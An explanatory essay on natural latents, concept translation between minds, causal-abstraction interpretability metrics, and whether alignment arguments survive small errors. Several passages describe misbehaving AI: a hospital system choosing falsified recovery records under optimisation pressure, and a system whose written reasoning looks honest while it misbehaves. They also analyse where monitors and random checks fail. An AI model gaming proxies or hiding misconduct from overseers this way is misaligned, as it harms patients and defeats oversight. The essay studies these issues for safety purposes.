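Another remedy is to build the latent by a fixed procedure, which draws a replacement for each observation from its distribution given all the other observations. The latent is the collection of replacements. For the channel, each of Alice's replacements is almost always a copy of the other string. Bob's are almost always random noise, but each has a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of being a copy.

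The two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal. But according to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value of the latent would imply about the strings. Their remaining disagreement is about which values are likely.

An addition to the post from July 2024 generalises this. For n observations, the average KL divergence between Alice's recipe and Bob's is at most n times the divergence between their predictions. The replacements are drawn independently, so the divergence between the recipes is a sum of one term per observation. By the chain rule, each term equals the divergence between the full predictions minus the divergence between the predictions for the other n − 1 observations. Dropping the subtracted divergences gives the bound.

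In general, this bound can't be improved by much, though the post calls it "mediocre" and expects a large improvement because the dropped parts should usually be big. In the channel example, Alice and Bob both expect each string on its own to be random, so the dropped parts are zero and the bound of 2 × 50 = 100 bits is exact. The same happens with any number n of bits if one agent is nearly sure that the bits are independent and the other is nearly sure that their sum is always even, because any n − 1 of them look like fair coin flips to both agents.

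A third observation can greatly reduce the divergence between the recipes, though. Suppose the channel has two outputs, and either both are copies of the input or all three strings are unrelated. To replace one string, an agent looks at the other two. If they match, Bob comes to agree with Alice that the channel copies, and if they differ, Alice comes to agree with Bob that it is broken. The divergence drops from 100 bits to practically nothing. Resampling works best where the remaining observations are enough to settle the disagreement.

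Even then, the guarantee is weaker than the original. Bob's resampled latent consists mostly of noise that no observation reveals, so it falls under the stochastic theory and fails the strict redundancy condition that translation requires.

### Agreeing on the world instead

The theory could also refer to one true distribution of the environment, with both agents looking for latents that are natural under it. The translation theorem would then apply directly, whatever Alice and Bob believe. But *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* notes that neither agent can observe the whole distribution, so they have to estimate the errors. This is hard when rare cases contain most of the information. To be 95 per cent confident that the empty latent leaves less than 0.01 bits unexplained, Bob would have to watch the channel about 300 million times without seeing it copy.

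*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* removes the distribution. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that prefers hypotheses with short programs. In the post's example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink, and the bartender has to work out which features define "one of those". Both have seen the same drinks, which the theory represents as strings of data.

A latent is now also a string. It mediates if storing it once, plus a separate remainder for each drink, is nearly the shortest way to describe all the drinks together. It is redundant if storing it with one remainder is nearly the shortest way to describe any single drink. A short program can then compute any redundant string from any mediating one. Its length is at most a constant times the sum of the two errors and the logarithm of the length of the shortest description of the data.

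Tiny mixtures do much less harm here. If Bob is strongly biased against copying, he needs about 50 extra bits to describe a copy, but once he has seen two matching strings, describing one as a copy of the other shortens his description by a million bits. The bias adds about 50 bits to the error and doesn't hide the concept.

In exchange, the theorem assumes that the agents have observed the same data, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". They must also share a programming language and the relevant background knowledge. No computer can calculate the lengths of shortest programs in general. For a million bits of data, the logarithm is about 20 bits before the unknown constant, so the theorem guarantees little about a concept that contains only a few bits. A review also points out that the post gives no rigorous example in which such latents exist.

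### Should concepts survive a small update?

Some readers questioned whether the counterexample shows a fault. One compared it to two rival theories of how the brain works. A short paper with a decisive experiment could make researchers abandon one theory and all of its concepts, whether they read the raw data, the full paper or just the abstract. The number of bits they read has little to do with the size of the system they are learning about. Another reader expected sudden changes of concept, like phase changes in physical systems, but hoped they would be rare.

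This is a reasonable view of how a mind should learn. If Bob finds out that the channel copies, he should start using the input string as a concept. But someone who relies on a translation needs to know when it will stop working, and they can't tell that from a small divergence between the two models.

The same readers disagreed about how often the problem would occur. One argued that slightly different training data probably wouldn't produce a disagreement like Alice and Bob's. That may be right, but nobody has measured it in trained networks. The variant in which Alice gives copying a one in 1,000 chance needs only a rare event in which one mind expects far more structure than the other does.

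When Wentworth and Lorell published their paper in September 2025, one reader hoped that an AI system that predicts a domain only slightly better than people do would have to share people's concepts in that domain. Wentworth replied that the theorems are not always robust when agreement on the observations is only approximate, though the version for Solomonoff inductors is. Another reader proposed letting an AI system gather new information and then reading a human concept off its updated latents. Wentworth expected such updates to run into the same problem.

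Work from 2026 mentions tiny mixtures but does not resolve this. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* treats them as essentially the same problem as the one per cent of noise that destroys exact common information. The two have a similar cause, but allowing approximate latents deals only with the noise, not with a disagreement between models. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* says that its Gaussian methods cannot reach "tiny-mixtures territory", meaning distributions that nearly split into separate groups. Lorell's computer-checked theorem of August 2026 covers such distributions, but it compares a blurred latent with a sharp one under a single distribution, so Alice and Bob would still have to agree on their predictions before using it together.

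## Which alignment arguments survive approximation?

A safety argument can use the bounds from earlier sections only if its premises match the theorems' premises. Five common arguments rely on abstractions, and small errors affect them very differently.

### Pointing an AI at human values

An AI system meant to serve human values has to find the things people care about in its own model of the world. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, it must also attach its goals to them. A system can understand perfectly what people mean by "friend" and still pursue something else.

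The argument that this is possible has four premises:

- People's values depend on the world only through certain concepts.
- Each of these concepts is a natural latent.
- The AI system makes the same predictions as people do about some shared observations, and its internal variables explain the correlations between them.
- Somebody can find the resulting translation and build the system's goal on it.

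The second and third premises hold only approximately. If the predictions match exactly, the translation theorem limits the uncertainty about the human concept to the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors, so the translation gets worse in proportion to them. But the outcome can get worse much faster once a system optimises for the translated concept.

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital and is meant to make patients well. Half of all patients are well. The system's concept of "well" matches the human one except in 1 situation in 1,000, where a patient's record shows a recovery but the patient is still ill. The human concept can be worked out from the system's concept and whether the two differ. The uncertainty about the human concept, given the system's, is therefore at most the entropy of a 1 in 1,000 event, which is 0.0114 bits. In this example it is 0.0104 bits.

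On average, this translation is excellent. It keeps about 99 per cent of the information, and replacing the human concept with the system's raises the average loss by at most 0.001 in any decision with losses between 0 and 1. If the system picked at random among the situations it classes as successes, the patient would be ill in about one case in 500.

But suppose the system also tries to save money, and a false record always costs less than a cure. Each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false record. If the system compares 1,000 independent plans and picks the cheapest apparent success, it will choose a false record 63 per cent of the time. With 10,000 plans, it will almost always do so. The two concepts are as close as before, but conditional entropy doesn't measure how many plans the system compares or whether its other goals favour the exceptions.

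To keep the chance of a false record below 1 per cent in a search over a million plans, the concepts could differ in at most 1 situation in 100 million. The best guess can be wrong with a probability of up to half the conditional entropy in bits, so to guarantee this, the limit on conditional entropy would have to be 20 billionths of a bit, more than 500,000 times smaller than 0.0114.

The conditions for a natural latent also fail in exactly these exceptional situations. Redundancy requires each observation to reveal whether the patient is well, and a false record doesn't. Because false records are rare in the data, they barely affect the average redundancy error. One reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised this kind of concern, comparing it to deception and to wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own measure of success. A reader of the 2025 paper added that people often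 care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

A defender can reply that the system's model probably does distinguish a cure from a false record, because predicting what a nurse will find at the bedside requires representing the illness as well as the paperwork. The model would then contain the human concept, and the mistake would be building the goal on the wrong variable. Overseers could correct this by choosing observations that are unlikely to mislead in the same situations, such as the record and a bedside visit. This is a good reply, but the translation theorem shows only that a translation exists, so somebody still has to find the right variable and check it in rare situations.

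Even the defenders don't think the simple theory is ready for this use. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will probably need more complicated structures of several latents. For a simple model of clusters, it describes an attempt to use two sets of latents, each of which is natural once the other is known. Wentworth has also said that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably deeply confused, and that the current aim is to complete a basic theory of agency first.

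### Do different minds form the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a broader claim that would support the argument about values. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that criticises the hypothesis, describes it as the view that some compact summaries of the world are so useful for prediction that we should expect many kinds of mind to converge on them.

The theorems imply convergence only if such summaries exist and the minds divide the world into the same observations and predict them identically. Each mind must also use a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Two such latents determine each other to within the sum of their errors, so convergence degrades in proportion to that sum as long as the predictions match exactly. If the predictions differ slightly, one mind can have a million-bit concept where the other has none. A concept that concerns only rare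 events may also have less entropy than the allowed error, and then the guarantee doesn't constrain it.

Wentworth and Lorell offer three kinds of evidence that convergence happens in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what a word could plausibly refer to. Neural networks contain features that people can interpret. Researchers have successfully merged networks and grafted parts of one onto another, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. This evidence makes convergence plausible as a general tendency, but it doesn't measure the mediation and redundancy errors for any particular concept.

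One reviewer of Wentworth's earlier work, who shares the hope behind it, found the mathematics much weaker than the claims. An early theorem required infinitely many variables, and the reviewer pointed out that it implied nothing about concepts like "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows. The reviewer also thought a second result assumed what it was supposed to explain. That result describes the form a probability distribution must take if a small summary of the data captures everything relevant about some hidden quantity. The reviewer wanted to know why such small summaries exist, and Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap.

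The 2025 theorem addresses the first criticism, because it applies to two finite observations and its error terms are explicit. It doesn't address the second, because it assumes that at least an approximate natural latent exists, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this isn't always the case.

The reviewer also expects that any definition loose enough to include windows will allow very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals will determine which ones it uses. The uniqueness result only partly answers this, because it covers a single pair of observations. A different pair can have a different latent, and the theorem doesn't determine which pairs a mind will care about.

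In *An Ontology of Representations: Limits of Universality* (2026), Margot Stakenborg accepts the mathematics of natural latents but argues against the further claim that reality contains a single set of concepts for all minds to find. Networks may resemble each other because they all learn from photographs and text that people made. Adding satellite images or medical scans broadens the sample, but people also designed and aimed the instruments that produced them.

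Stakenborg also thinks the existing evidence is biased. Many vision networks learn to detect edges, but this is close to the mathematically best way to encode an image, so their agreement is unsurprising. There is much less evidence about concepts like "dog" or "tree". Researchers tend to notice features that match their expectations, and may pay less attention to one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

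A commenter on the essay replied with experiments on a network that learns which things tend to occur close together in time. Shuffling the data's order removed 95 per cent of the signal, so the network wasn't just picking up overall frequencies. The method worked on gene expression as well as text. On one test of transfer it scored 0.902, where simple similarity scored 0.534 and random guessing would score 0.5. These results suggest that some of what networks learn comes from structure in the world. However, the commenter also found that a network with 97 per cent accuracy on its training data had only memorised the data and transferred nothing, while the same design produced reusable concepts when there was too much data to memorise.

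It may be enough for alignment if AI systems trained on human data share human concepts. The theorem suits this modest version of the hypothesis because it requires only that two agents agree about some observations, and assumes nothing about how reality is divided. Stakenborg agrees that such convergence would be useful, but notes that it depends on how companies train their systems. The convergence could weaken if future systems gather their own data with unfamiliar instruments. Wentworth expects that most human concepts can be translated into a strong AI's terms, but has given a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposing view is basically correct.

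### Does a goal survive a better world model?

A system that keeps learning may replace the model in which its designers stated its goal. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about scientific theories applies here too. If a goal refers to a natural latent, a new model that makes the same predictions and explains the same correlations must contain the old concept. The goal can carry over if the system connects it to that concept.

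The weak premise is that the new model makes the same predictions as the old one, since a model is usually better because it makes different predictions. For example, learning that water is H₂O changed what people expected in a chemistry laboratory, but not what they expected of a river. The theorem can therefore apply only to observations on which the old and new models agree.

Within that range, the size of the resulting error depends on how it is measured. If the two models' predictions differ by 0.01 in total variation, the chance of a wrong guess about the old concept rises by at most one percentage point. But the error can increase abruptly when measured in bits.

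Outside the range of agreement, an old concept may have several possible successors. Stakenborg uses the example of mass. In Newton's theory, mass is conserved and is the same for every observer. Relativity has both a rest mass, which doesn't depend on speed, and a relativistic mass, which does. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, they differ by 0.005 per cent, so either is a good translation of Newton's concept. At 90 per cent, they differ by a factor of 2.3. If a designer who knew only Newton's theory told a system to keep the mass of a probe below some limit, the theory wouldn't determine which mass the limit applies to.

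The same difficulty could arise for a moral concept such as consent or harm. A new model might reveal distinctions that people never had to make, and several of them would fit the old concept equally well in every familiar case. The old goal didn't determine which one to use, so better mathematics wouldn't resolve this.

New evidence can also make a translation unreliable, even if the model stays the same. If a translation is wrong with probability a overall, it can be wrong with probability as high as a/q after the system learns something that had probability q. In the hospital example, a is 0.001. If the system learns that it is in one of the situations with a false record, q is also 0.001 and the old translation is certain to be wrong. An approximate link between two agents' latents is therefore reliable only if what they learn isn't too surprising. One reader of the 2025 paper observed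 that, once two agents agree on their predictions, the link holds whatever either of them later learns, which is true if the link is exact.

Some sceptics of natural abstraction describe a more serious failure. A system might predict human approval accurately as long as there is a real person to predict. If it later has to rely on its internal model of that person instead, the model may be a set of proxies that matched the person only in the situations where the system learned them.

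The most promising reply uses the version of the theory based on short programs, which still works when agents who have seen the same data disagree strongly. A new scientific theory still has to account for the old data, however much its predictions about new cases differ. This gives some reason to expect concepts that describe past observations to survive, but it doesn't determine how a goal should apply to situations that neither model had covered.

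### Does a simple causal account certify a network?

Lorenz and Tull write that a causal abstraction can provide a "gold standard" of interpretability, because it links a network's internal workings to a model that people can understand. To certify behaviour in this way, a developer has to establish several things:

- The simple model correctly predicts what happens when somebody intervenes on the network.
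- The tests cover the inputs and interventions that will matter in use.
- The map between the two models is simple enough for a match to be informative.
- The simple model itself behaves acceptably.

The first condition almost always holds only approximately, and in practice the second does too. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often swapping internal values has the effect the simple model predicts. As *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out, this measure uses only the simple model's output, not its variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

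The score also depends heavily on which interventions researchers choose. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98 per cent accuracy. Asiaee used several methods to reduce one layer from 512 units to 256. In both the original and the simplified network, Asiaee then swapped the values of a random selection of the remaining units between two images. The table shows how often the two networks still gave the same answer.

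| How the 256 units were obtained | Each unit swapped with probability 10% | Each unit swapped with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A high score on the milder test isn't strong evidence for a particular explanation, because even a simplification that discards half the units at random scores over 95 per cent. A developer who ran only that test could report 99 per cent fidelity, although no simplification came close to 90 per cent on the harsher test.

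Asiaee also studied the language model GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier researchers had attributed this prediction to small groups of attention heads, which move information between words. Asiaee corrupted the prompt and then restored only the heads in one of these groups. Restoring 3 to 13 of the model's 144 heads recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the original preference for the correct name. With 2,000 tests, the lower confidence limits were between 95 and 97 per cent. Asiaee stresses that this certifies an average over the stated tests, and doesn't show that the explanation captures the network's real causal structure.

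### What does 70 per cent accuracy mean?

Intermediate scores are common and hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation that predicts 70 per cent of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared explanations such as "it adds the first two, then the third". In the middle layers, several explanations were partly accurate. An explanation with no intermediate steps, "it adds all three", was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it doesn't show how the network does the addition.

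Pîslar and colleagues then trained the model on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. No single explanation was perfectly accurate on more than about half of the inputs, but combinations that applied different explanations to different inputs were perfectly accurate on 75 and 88 per cent of them. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, every explanation covered all the inputs, so that threshold was too low to show which explanation was better.

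Li and colleagues found a fairly accurate explanation that was wrong. They trained a network to evaluate "(A and B) or C" and found a part of it that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78 per cent. When they sorted the inputs by whether the explanation worked, they found that this part tracked only C. C is the same as the final answer unless A and B are both true, which happens a quarter of the time, so the explanation failed systematically in that kind of situation.

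Li and colleagues found similar patterns in larger models. Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, read descriptions of ten people and answered questions such as "Who filled a cup?" The proposed explanation was that the model finds the right person by their position in the list. When Li and colleagues swapped values in both directions, only 24 per cent of the pairs of prompts behaved as this explanation predicts. It worked well for the first three positions and the last, but badly for the six in between.

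Researchers looked for the part of the internal state of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. Swapping this part between cities had the predicted effect only 14.3 per cent of the time overall, but about 98 per cent of the time when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. The high figures are limited evidence of success, because a swap between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer.

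These results show why a low average error isn't enough to guarantee behaviour. If losses range from 0 to 1 and a simple model mispredicts 1 per cent of the tested cases, relying on it adds at most 0.01 to the average loss across all the tested cases. But if the mispredicted cases are 50 times as common in real use, the added loss can be 0.5. A sharp threshold further along a chain of abstractions can also turn a tiny error into a wrong decision.

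### When any network matches any algorithm

A perfect score also doesn't always show that a network uses the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task if any map between them is allowed. The assumptions include that each layer still contains all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A complicated enough map can then decode the input, run the algorithm itself, and pick internal values that lead to the required output, whether or not the network uses the algorithm.

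They also built such maps in practice. In a test on identifying who receives an object in a sentence, non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. The maps also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to do the task. In a simpler test on a small network that compares pairs of inputs, they reached over 80 per cent accuracy with random weights.

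Researchers can reply that they normally allow only linear maps. With this restriction, the match in the sentence task became nearly perfect only once the network was fully trained, so the score reflected something the network had learned. The theorem also proves that a suitable map exists without showing that anyone could learn it from limited data and apply it to new inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the restriction assumes networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that some concepts aren't stored that way. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

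Developers can make more modest claims instead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, and requires that training prepare the network for those interventions. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise inputs for which an explanation works. In the Gemma experiment, the explanation was 98 per cent accurate on the inputs the best classifier accepted. A monitoring system could rely on the explanation for those inputs and use another safeguard for the rest, but an optimiser might still find inputs the classifier wrongly accepts.

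### Is overseeing a summary as good as seeing everything?

The argument for acting on a summary, or overseeing a system through one, has the strongest mathematical support. By Le Cam's criterion, the extra loss is at most the summary's deficiency times the largest possible loss, whatever the decision and the state of the world. This assumes that losses are bounded and that the list of states is complete.

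When the system writes the summary itself, as a language model does when it writes out its reasoning before answering, the overseer also has to assume that the answer follows from the reasoning. Two recent papers describe ways to test this assumption.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate document into a decision. For example, a model might fill in a marking scheme for a student's answer and then give a total mark. If the model fills in the scheme wrongly, the researchers correct it and ask for the mark again. They also make counterfactual changes to the scheme. Because the rule determines the right mark for every version, they can check whether the model's mark follows from the scheme.

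*LIFT* (2025) changes one step of a model's reasoning and measures how much the log probability of the original answer falls. The score can show that a step has influence, but it is a poor guide to how much the step affects a decision. A fall in probability from 0.0001 to 0.000001 scores 4.6 nats, although it makes almost no practical difference, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.50 scores only 0.68 nats. The score also doesn't show whether anything outside the written reasoning influences the answer, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

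Even a strong result on such tests is usually an average, while deficiency measures the error in the worst state. Suppose a system's written reasoning is accurate 99 per cent of the time, and in the other 1 per cent the system misbehaves but writes what an honest system would. A reader can't tell these two states apart, so the deficiency for the question of whether the system is misbehaving is 0.5, the same as with no written reasoning.

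Overseers can improve on this by checking some of the full data. Suppose they fully inspect a random 10 per cent of actions. For a single action, the deficiency falls only from 0.5 to 0.45. But if a misbehaving system would misbehave 30 times, the inspections have a 96 per cent chance of catching it at least once, and the deficiency for the question of whether it ever misbehaves falls to 0.02. Random checks therefore work well against repeated misconduct but offer little protection if a single action could be catastrophic.

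### The five arguments compared

| Argument | Weakest premise | What happens as errors grow | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI's model contains the concepts that human values depend on | Every observation reveals the valued concept, even in rare situations | The translation worsens in proportion; outcomes can fail almost completely under a strong search | Worst-case limits on the mismatch, weaker optimisation, and observations that don't fail together |
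| Different minds converge on the same concepts | The minds make the same predictions about the same observations | Proportional if predictions match exactly; can jump if they nearly match; no content for concepts with very little entropy | Guarantees that count wrong guesses, and measurements of the errors for particular concepts |
| A goal survives a better world model | The new model agrees with the old one | Proportional in wrong guesses where the models agree; undetermined where they don't | A procedure for consulting people when an old concept has several successors |
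| A simple causal account certifies a network | The tests represent real use | Proportional for the tested cases; can jump at sharp thresholds; no content if any map is allowed | Simple maps, harsher interventions, and separate results for different kinds of input |
| A summary is as good as the full state | The summary covers every dangerous state, and losses are limited | Proportional to the deficiency and the largest loss; no bound for new states | Limits on what one action can do, and random checks of the full data |
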